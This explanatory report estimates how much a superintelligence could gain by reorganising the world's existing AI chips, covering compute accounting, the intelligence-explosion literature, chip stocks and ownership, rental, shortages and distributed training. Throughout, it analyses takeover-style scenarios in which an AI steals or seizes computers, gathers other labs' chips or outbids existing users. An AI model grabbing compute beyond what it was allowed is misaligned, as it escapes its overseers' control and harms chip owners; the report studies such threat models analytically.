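# How much could a superintelligence gain from the computers that already exist?

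## What does the question mean, and where did it come from?

The question is how much more a superintelligence could get out of a fixed stock of ordinary chips by using them differently. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. *Hyper Intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, uses a phrase similar to "almost all" to exclude systems that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks, such as chess programs. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued since the 1960s about how fast a superintelligence could improve itself, and part of that argument concerns hardware. If it needed new kinds of computer to get much more done, it would have to wait for somebody to invent and build them, but it could start at once if it could get most of the gain from chips already in data centres.

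### Measuring computing power

Compute means either computing power or the total amount of calculation done with it. The total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and computing power is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a modelling paper on computing as an instrument of national power, compares the two to a stock and a flow. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

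That rate, 10^15 FLOP/s, is roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip can reach at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up sixteen binary digits. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, so analysts measure other chips against it, and an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, calculates H100-equivalents in its *AI Chip Sales* database from each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. By that count, one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s. Using 16-bit speeds instead would rarely change the ratio much, because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers are half as wide. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 600,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, each rated at 780 to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, as 460,000 H100-equivalents, which also puts one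 H100 at about 10^15 FLOP/s. These are all rated speeds, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can diverge from them. An AI could try to close that gap.

AI developers use compute mainly for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 at peak speed would need about 3,200 years for that, and 100,000 of them would need under twelve days, though no real cluster holds its peak speed for so long. After training, the same chips can run copies of the model. Researchers also use chips for experiments, such as training a small model to see whether a new idea works. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats this experimental compute separately because a shortage of it could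 hold up research even when there is plenty of compute to run AI models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines one model as more algorithmically efficient than another if it achieves the same performance with less training or inference compute. Economists often express this efficiency in terms of "effective compute". *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, defines software efficiency as the number of effective FLOP per physical FLOP, with 2025 software set at 1. If that number rose to 10, each physical operation would do the work of ten operations under 2025 software, on the same chips.

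### What counts as reorganising

Reorganising means getting more from existing chips. An AI could do it with four levers:

- It could gather more chips, by renting, buying or stealing capacity that now does other work.
- It could run its chips better. A chip that stands idle, or waits for data from its neighbours, counts towards the world's total and does no thinking.
- It could find better algorithms, for training or for inference.
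- It could choose better experiments. Researchers call this skill research taste, and one can measure it by progress per experiment.

The question excludes exotic hardware, meaning types of computing devices that nobody mass-produces today. Examples include molecular computers, large-scale quantum computers, and reversible computers, which save energy by not erasing information.

Building more ordinary chips falls between the two, because it needs no new kind of device but does need factories and time. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. When AI improves software, the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, and improvements made after training take much less time. When AI improves chip designs, factories must adopt the new technology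 and then print a useful number of chips, which takes many months. When AI and robots build additional factories, the delay is years. They estimate that even with a finished design, printing as many chips as the world already has would take about twelve months at the recent pace of production.

Only the software loop can run entirely on a fixed stock of chips. The assumption that the stock is fixed fairly describes a few weeks or months, when factories add little to the total. It becomes artificial over several years, because ordinary factories would keep shipping chips whatever the AI did.

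### From Good to the hardware overhang

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on early computer designs with Alan Turing, set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument leaves open whether the better designs would be better programs or better computers. In remarks quoted on organism.earth, Good said that electronic parts might pulse a million times faster than the brain's, but that the machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. Good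 also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before 2000.

A series of 2008 blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who was then debating the economist Robin Hanson, is much more explicit about the idea that an AI might jump ahead on existing hardware. One of them, *Hard Takeoff*, describes an AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors. It is improving itself, but so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take fifty years. It then gains computing power, with no improvement in its software, by taking over badly defended computers across the internet or by doing paid work and renting a bigger cloud. Yudkowsky guesses that 10,000 times the computing power might make such an AI improve itself only ten times faster.

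Taken alone that is a modest gain, since the fifty-year backlog would still take five years. But the argument also depends on every later improvement to the code running on 10,000 times as much hardware, so that each one does more to help find the next. Yudkowsky compares this to piling up uranium, where the atoms behave as they always did but a large enough pile can sustain a chain reaction. The post also names less obvious reserves. Processors ran at about two billion cycles per second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times per second, so a well-designed AI might have a far higher serial speed (how fast one copy thinks, as distinct from how many copies run at once). Yudkowsky also suspected that people make inefficient use of the experimental data they already have. Nearly all of today's discussion is there in outline, but the claims are qualitative, because Yudkowsky doubted that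 anyone could predict the course of such a takeoff with mathematics.

A companion post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, distinguishes a one-off gain from a self-sustaining one. Somebody who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond paying $500 a year will earn $100,500 a year from then on. If they reinvest the interest instead, they get exponential growth. Gathering existing chips is more like buying the single bond, because an AI can do it only until it has all the chips it can get. Better algorithms could act like reinvested interest, as long as each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

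Whether that happens is the subject of Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on what it calls returns on cognitive reinvestment: how much additional thinking ability an AI gets when it spends its present ability on improving itself. The report borrows a number, *k*, from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Applied loosely to AI, the number gives three cases:

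- With *k* below 1 there is a "fizzle". Suppose that an amount of work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*), and the AI reinvests that. Starting from 1,000 units of work, and using natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the process stalls almost immediately.
- With *k* slightly above 1 there is "combustion". AI speeds up the whole economy by degrees, and no single system pulls away. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
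- With *k* well above 1 there is an "explosion". The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals orders of magnitude more computing power, "without the need to build new chip factories first". Once those gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories and use them to build molecular machinery, including much faster processors.

The case for an intelligence explosion thus has two stages. An AI first improves using existing chips, and it moves on to exotic hardware only if those gains make it capable enough.

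The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide public. *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on the book, summarises the forms that Bostrom thought superintelligence could take. A "speed" superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, and a "quality" superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage at all. A "collective" one consists of many smaller minds, and it gets better when it gains members or organises them better, which is reorganising in its plainest form. For the pace of improvement Bostrom used a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, from the same group, sets out:

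rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort spent making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought the recalcitrance of hardware might be low, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it.

The reading group questioned why developers would leave additional hardware unused until their AI reached human level, if that hardware was cheap and useful. Such reserves can be used only once, and developers have probably used them already. One participant answered that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that its makers could not, but conceded that this applies better to a few people in a basement than to a large government project. Later events support the objection. Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI of 2008 began with a thousand processors, whereas You et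 al. estimate that Amazon and the AI company Anthropic had put about 1.3 million AI chips into two sites by January 2026. An AI that starts with that much hardware has less left to gather, relative to what it already has.

The usual name for such a reserve is a hardware overhang. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, defines it in *Hardware overhang* as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AIs already exists when the software for them arrives. As soon as one such AI exists, there could be many. If the software instead arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful AIs stay rare. Yudkowsky still holds a version of the 2008 view. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page in the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, argues that an AI need not build its own computing infrastructure "when it can use our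 computers".

### A way to keep the accounts

A rough formula helps to keep the different sources of gain apart. It is a bookkeeping device introduced here, and no law of nature stands behind it:

gain in thinking done ≈ (growth in hardware gathered) × (growth in the fraction put to useful work) × (growth in algorithmic efficiency)

If an AI gathered ten times as many chips, raised the useful fraction from 25% to 50% and made its algorithms five times as efficient, it would do 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 times as much thinking. These numbers are invented for illustration.

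Published work multiplies efficiency by hardware in a similar way. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, with a factor of 25 from better algorithms and 300,000 from greater use of hardware. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply growth in inference efficiency, which they take to be about tenfold a year, by growth in inference compute, which is about 2.5-fold, to get 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort. Tadepalli comes closest to this report's question by defining effective compute as efficiency multiplied by a fixed stock of physical compute.

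The formula lists the useful fraction separately because it has a fixed upper limit. *Why AI may not foom*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a program running at 25% efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. The post applies this argument to software improvement in general. The argument certainly holds for the share of a chip's time that goes to useful work, which cannot exceed 100%. It is weaker for algorithms, because nobody knows the least compute that a given piece of thinking requires.

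The factors also affect one another, so multiplying separate best guesses can mislead. Adding chips in distant places raises the hardware total, but the chips may spend more time waiting for each other, which lowers the useful fraction. Experiments to find better algorithms occupy chips that could otherwise be used for thinking. But the factors can also reinforce one another. *Hard Takeoff* argued that an algorithmic improvement is worth more to an AI that has more hardware to run it on.

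The formula also does not measure how good the thinking is. *Hard Takeoff* says that "4 chimps != 1 human", and Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, if AI becomes more efficient but cannot do more kinds of research task, it eventually has to wait for humans to do the rest. A superintelligence would by definition have few such gaps in its cognitive abilities, but it would still depend on work that requires more than thinking.

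That dependence is why only three of the four levers appear in the formula. Thinking produces results only through experiments and action, and better experiments change how much an AI gets from any given amount of thinking. *Superintelligence 6* reports the writer Kevin Kelly's criticism that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon limit it. *Sustained Strong Recursion* allows for a similar limit in its scenario of researchers who run as software on the chips they design. Chips 64 times as fast make their research 64 times as fast, but only if their sensors and manipulators keep up. If those are the scarce resource, the result depends on how fast they improve.

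Many experiments in AI research run on computers, and chips may be the scarce resource. A compute bottleneck is the point at which more or better thinking adds little because the compute for experiments is fixed. Suppose a project spends nine tenths of its time on thinking and one tenth on waiting for experiments. Making the thinking a thousand times faster would make the whole project just under ten times faster. To make it much faster than that, the AI would have to get by with fewer or shorter experiments.

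## How much computing hardware exists, and how much could one system gather?

The most an AI could gain by gathering existing chips is the total computing power that exists divided by the computing power it already has. An AI that starts with a tenth of the world's AI chips, for example, can gain at most tenfold by gathering the rest. This limit is easier to calculate than the limit on any other way of getting more from existing chips. The total and the AI's starting amount are both uncertain, but public estimates of each have improved a good deal since 2025.

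### The world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, that comes to 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

The total has grown a lot since then. The same article implies that it was about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts growth over the following year at 2.6 times. Together, these give about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At that pace, the total will pass 50 million around the end of 2026. Individual suppliers now ship enough to increase it noticeably. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of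 them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had a tenth of the computing power of everything sold by the end of 2025.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for hardware. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find slower growth since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

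These are estimates, because most chip makers do not publish exact sales. For Nvidia and AMD, You and colleagues work back from revenue. AMD, for example, took in $2.34 billion from data-centre products in the first quarter of 2024, of which they attribute about 30% to AI chips. They split that money among AMD's models and divide each share by a typical price. One model, the MI300X, sold for perhaps $12,500, which gives about 34,000 chips. Each has, on paper, about 1.3 times the computing power of an H100, so AMD's MI300X sales that quarter come to 46,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 33,000 to 62,000.

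You et al. use different methods for other companies. For Google's TPUs, they use Broadcom's reported revenue from AI semiconductors, 65 to 70% of which comes from custom chips, according to its executives. They estimate what Google pays for a TPU from the cost of making one and Broadcom's profit margin, then use that price to convert spending into a number of chips. For Amazon, they start from the 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at its two big sites for Anthropic, judge that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips, and arrive at 2.5 million. For Huawei, they rely on other analysts, who disagree. You et al.'s best estimate for 2025 is about 800,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China.

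Epoch AI says that most of its intervals span about a factor of two from bottom to top. The dataset covers only the five largest designers of AI chips, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Including retired chips makes little difference, because the stock grows so fast that old chips are a small part of it.

Many of the chips are not running yet, which is a bigger complication for an AI that wants to use them. Chip makers often record a sale when they deliver to a company that assembles servers, and the finished machines then have to reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the whole lag between sale and operation is one quarter,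 or about 12 million if it is two.

So between a fifth and two fifths of the chips sold were not yet in service. A system that could install them all at once would increase the number in service by 25 to 67%, without taking any from anyone else. It could do this only once, and would need electricians, finished buildings and a lot of power. When the total stood at about 15 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. Data centres need roughly twice as much power as the chips inside them.

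A count in H100-equivalents also undervalues the newest chips for running large AI models. The unit measures peak arithmetic, but running a large model often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, and newer chips have improved more in memory speed than in arithmetic. Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year when its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The number of copies of itself that a system could run would therefore depend on which chips it got, as well as on their total in H100-equivalents.

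### All the other computers

AI chips are a small minority of the world's processors. There are also billions of phones, over a billion personal computers, and many gaming graphics cards and ordinary servers. Nobody tracks the combined computing power of these other devices nearly as carefully as the number of AI chips, and the best-known estimates are old.

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that all general-purpose computers in 2007 could together carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. This capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986, and most of it was in personal computers. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have about 3,000 times as much capacity, though the comparison is rough because an instruction is not the same as a floating-point operation.

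AI Impacts later estimated that the world's total computing capacity at the end of 2015 was between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. It rejected an earlier extrapolation of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s because maintaining that much hardware would have cost more than a tenth of the world's economic output, even at the prices of the most cost-efficient chips. Continuing Hilbert and López's growth rate for eight more years gives about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which agrees fairly well with AI Impacts' range. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have 13 to 100 times the computing power that AI Impacts estimated for all the world's computers combined at the end of 2015.

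Only rough estimates are possible for now. Suppose 200 million gaming cards are in use, each performing 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, along with 5 billion phones performing 10^12 each. The cards would add 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s and the phones 5 × 10^21, together a little under half of the end-2025 total for AI chips. These inputs are round guesses, and either product could be several times too high or too low. The phone estimate depends heavily on which part of the device is counted, because many phones have a small dedicated AI processor with a much higher rating than the rest of the device.

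By this calculation, consumer devices might raise a system's maximum capacity by half, but they would probably raise its useful capacity by much less. A phone has little memory, a battery and a slow connection, and whether such machines can work together at all depends on networking. The rest of the calculation uses only AI chips.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A few companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. The chips are also concentrated geographically. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

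The number of chips a company owns doesn't show how many its AI lab can use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all they need from cloud companies. Google's and Meta's AI labs, by contrast, cannot use many of the chips their parent companies own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, such companies also rent chips to customers and use them to run the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

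Who uses the chips matters more than who owns them when estimating what an AI could gather, since an AI developed at OpenAI would start with the chips OpenAI rents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the most at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). OpenAI is also the best documented, because it has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because they depend on how the parent companies divide their chips, which neither discloses in full.

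OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 11% of the total if 16 million were running, or 15% if 12 million were. The five labs that Epoch AI believes had the most compute had 6.1 million between them, which is 38% of the higher total or 51% of the lower one. Epoch AI used slightly different numbers and concluded that the five probably had less than half.

Nobody has a full breakdown of how the other half or more was used. Epoch AI's candidates are smaller AI developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, recommender systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

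### The ceiling, and how it shrinks

A system that already has a share *s* of the running chips can gain at most a factor of 1/*s* by gathering the rest. The table applies this limit to the estimates for the end of 2025.

| Starting with the chips of | H100-equivalents (millions) | Ceiling if 12 million were running | Ceiling if 16 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 6.9 times | 9.2 times |
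| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 7.6 times | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 10 times | 13 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 12 times | 16 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 20 times | 26 times |
| All five together | 6.13 | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |

A system that started with OpenAI's chips could therefore multiply its computing power by about 7 to 10, a range that allows for rounding in OpenAI's share. A system that started with the chips of all five labs could multiply its computing power by little more than 2. The bottom row matters if several labs build comparable systems at about the same time, or if one system has already taken over the leading labs' chips.

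These ceilings assume that the system gets every chip and that nobody else runs anything. More realistically, if it starts with a share *s* of all chips and gets a fraction *f* of the rest, its gain is 1 + *f* × (1/*s* − 1). If 16 million chips are running and the system gets a quarter of everybody else's, it would have about 3 times as many chips as it began with if it started at OpenAI, and 1.4 times as many if it started with all five labs.

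A system that starts small could multiply its computing power by more. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, so a system that started with only the research half could double its chips without leaving the company, though this would cut off around a billion users. The most dramatic scenarios assume a much smaller start. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario gained 10,000 times its original computing power. To match that with the chips running at the end of 2025, a system would have to start with about 1,600 H100-equivalents. A lab might well test a new system on that few, but it would have far more on hand and could move them to the new system in an afternoon. Most of the 10,000-fold gain would therefore come from the lab's own decision to use its chips.

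The world's stock of AI chips is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, which makes it seven times larger in two years and nine times larger in a little over 2.3. A system that started at OpenAI and took over every running chip would therefore gain roughly as much computing power as a lab would by keeping its share of the market for about two years. For a system that started with all five labs, the gain would equal a year's growth at most. But taking over chips might be much faster than waiting for that growth, and a lead of one or two years in computing power could matter a great deal if the rest of AI research was moving quickly.

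AI labs are taking a growing share of the world's AI compute, which leaves less for a system to gather beyond its own lab's chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. A system that starts with both labs' chips could multiply its compute by at most 5 when their share is 20%, by 2.5 at 40%, and by 1.25 at 80%.

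More recent data suggest it could fall faster. If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year instead of threefold, the share would double in about 1.6 years and reach 80% in a little over three. The growth assumed for the labs has held up so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Their computing power should grow faster than their spending, because each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year.

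In early 2026, OpenAI's computing power was forecast to grow about fourfold over the year, to around 7 million H100-equivalents. If the number of chips running worldwide grew 2.6-fold, to between 31 and 42 million, the ceiling for a system that started with OpenAI's chips would have fallen from 7 to 9 times at the end of 2025 to between 4.5 and 6 times at the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and OpenAI may not have got everything it planned to rent.

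The trend cannot continue for long once the labs have taken most of the chips, because the labs' growth will then depend on how many new chips factories can make.

### Reallocation and rental

The limits above apply however an AI gets its hardware. In some scenarios it takes over machines without their owners' permission, but it, or the company that runs it, could also acquire a lot of computing power legally.

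An AI could gain computing power most quickly if the company that owns it gave it more of the chips the company already has. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 (with a one-quarter lag), and by Epoch AI's median estimate DeepMind used 1.6 million of them. Giving DeepMind all of them would multiply its compute by about 2.5. Meta owned about 2.3 million, including some it had not yet installed, and its lab used 1 million, so its lab could gain by a similar factor.

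Doing this would be expensive for both Google and Meta. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which has contracts to honour. Anthropic is one of the largest cloud customers, so some of the compute DeepMind gained would be taken from another leading lab. Google and Meta also use chips to rank posts and advertisements, which brings in much of the money they spend on more chips. Still, management can change priorities quickly. Outside analysts thought that Meta split its chips about evenly between recommender systems and advanced AI in mid-2025, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that the split has since shifted well towards AI.

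Companies without their own chips have to rent them, and their spending gives a sense of what it would cost to gather computing power on a large scale. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had an average of about a million H100-equivalents, so each cost roughly $16,000 a year. By the higher estimate of the total, about 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five leading labs at the end of 2025. Renting them all at OpenAI's average cost would take about $160 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

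A superintelligence might earn that much. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, with AI that falls well short of superintelligence. The best argument for a large gain from renting is that computing power tends to go to whoever can do the most valuable work with it, and by assumption a superintelligence could do more with a chip than anyone else. It might then be able to outbid the people already using the machines, and so would not need to find idle ones.

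Price would limit how much a superintelligence could rent, because trying to rent 10 million H100-equivalents would push prices above last year's. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their purchases were small compared with what a superintelligence would need to approach its ceiling.

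Contracts are another obstacle, because cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to existing customers and new deals take time to deliver. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google, but the capacity will arrive over several years. The fastest large transfer so far came from a competitor. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A willing owner can therefore hand over a very large block of chips in one deal, though Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price. The deal would have added nothing to a system that already had the chips of all five labs, because those include xAI's.

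### The shortage of 2026

The more other people want chips, the harder they would be to gather. If much of the world's capacity sat idle, a newcomer could get it cheaply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares how much text the world's chips could produce with how much people might want. It counts text in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI imagined one large model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. These chips have about 40% of the world's AI computing power. To answer a request, a chip first processes the prompt, which takes mostly arithmetic, then generates the answer one token at a time, which takes mostly moving data out of memory. Epoch AI calculated the time for each step from the chips' specifications, then adjusted the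 results to fit 111 real test runs. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips, the adjustment cut the estimated output from a theoretical 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

The number of tokens the chips could generate depends heavily on the length of the prompts. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, the figure drops to 6 billion. It drops to 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, as when an AI agent works through a large body of code. For a fixed model, all three figures grow about 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips.

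Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI started from reported figures for two groups of heavy users, Meta's whole workforce and some of Apple's software engineers. It estimated that if every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it as intensively, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The high end relies on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which is a limit and probably well above what most of them spend. To measure growth, Epoch AI looked at the total number of tokens that AI providers process, which has risen about tenfold a year.

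If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, even a fivefold surplus would last only about eighteen months. The most generous supply figure and the highest demand figure would give a surplus of that size. With very long prompts, there may be no surplus at all.

But the same analysis also contains evidence of spare capacity. Actual traffic from all providers came to about 5 billion tokens per second, most of it probably input. Epoch AI calculates that the Nvidia chips it modeled could have served all of this traffic with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, at short or medium prompt lengths. The remaining chips were not necessarily idle, since labs also use them to train models and run experiments, and the best models may well be larger than Kimi K2.6. Still, the shortage seems to be mainly in capacity for large models and long tasks, which is the kind a superintelligence would want.

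By May 2026 Anthropic had cut its users' quotas at peak hours and was encouraging them to work at other times. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, chip production is limiting how fast companies can add computing power.

A shortage makes chips more expensive to gather, but it does not reduce the maximum the system could gather. In a shortage, nearly every chip the system gets will come from somebody who was using it and who may have a contract, political influence or both. Better software could ease this problem. If owners can serve their existing users with smaller and cheaper models, as Epoch AI expects, they can release chips without anybody losing a service.

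### State direction

Governments could override prices and contracts. CNAS argues that the shortage gives the United States more leverage and more reason to ensure that every chip goes to its "highest-value use". China has gone further towards managing its supply centrally. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) reports that Beijing has tightened approvals, set minimum utilisation levels, and begun to explore a state-run national cloud that would pool and allocate computing capacity.

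The gain from such a pool depends on the country. If China has about a tenth of the world's AI chips, pooling them all would have given it about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, barely more than OpenAI alone was using. Chinese chips are also housed in smaller sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A Chinese lab could greatly increase its small stock of hardware and still have less than its American rivals.

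The United States could do much more. If 72% of running chips are there and the government assigned them all to one system, a system that started with OpenAI's share would have 5 to 6.6 times as much hardware, at end-2025 levels. A system that started with the chips of all five leading labs would have 1.4 to 1.9 times as much, if those chips were all in the country. To do this, the government would have to shut down nearly every other use of AI chips in the country, including by its own agencies.

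## Could scattered computers work together as one system?

The world's AI chips are spread across hundreds of buildings on several continents. A system that controlled all of them could not use them as one big computer, because chips working on the same task have to exchange data, and data moves far more slowly between buildings than inside one. How much this matters depends on the task.

No single data centre holds much of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025 the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, or 3 to 4% of the chips then running. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, about 3.5% of all the chips sold by then, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed it as the largest in November. The largest data centre's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024,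 only slightly faster than the world's stock has grown. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold about 44% of the world's AI compute, or half a percent each on average.

If a job has to stay in one building, chips elsewhere do little for it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was already using nearly four times as many chips as the largest building held. To spread a job beyond one building, a system has to cope with limited memory on each device, limited bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second) between devices, and delay over distance.

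### Memory on each device

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 25 H100s just to hold such a model. Training needs more memory because the chips also store a correction for every parameter and running averages of earlier corrections. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 16 terabytes for the same model, or 200 H100s.

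A gaming card has perhaps 8 to 24 gigabytes of memory, and most phones have less, so a single consumer device cannot hold a large model, but it can hold part of one. In BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer network for running models, each member's graphics card loads some of a model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next card. The start-up Pluralis also splits models across machines to train them. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes its software as built for unreliable machines and slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Pluralis has trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters on volunteers' machines.

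Slicing a model across machines avoids the memory limit of any one machine, but every calculation then depends on the network. Larger models spend a smaller share of their time on communication. If a model's layers are twice as wide, each machine passes on twice as much data but does four times as much arithmetic.

### Bandwidth between devices

The usual way to train a model across many machines is to give each group of chips its own copy and a different share of the data. At every step, each group computes a correction to every parameter. The groups then average their corrections and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Each group's corrections take up as much space as the model.

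For the trillion-parameter model, each group has to send 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. That takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, which a good home connection might provide, and 40 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, a speed that data centres use between machines. A training run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Epoch AI calculated that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each of the 235,000 steps for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

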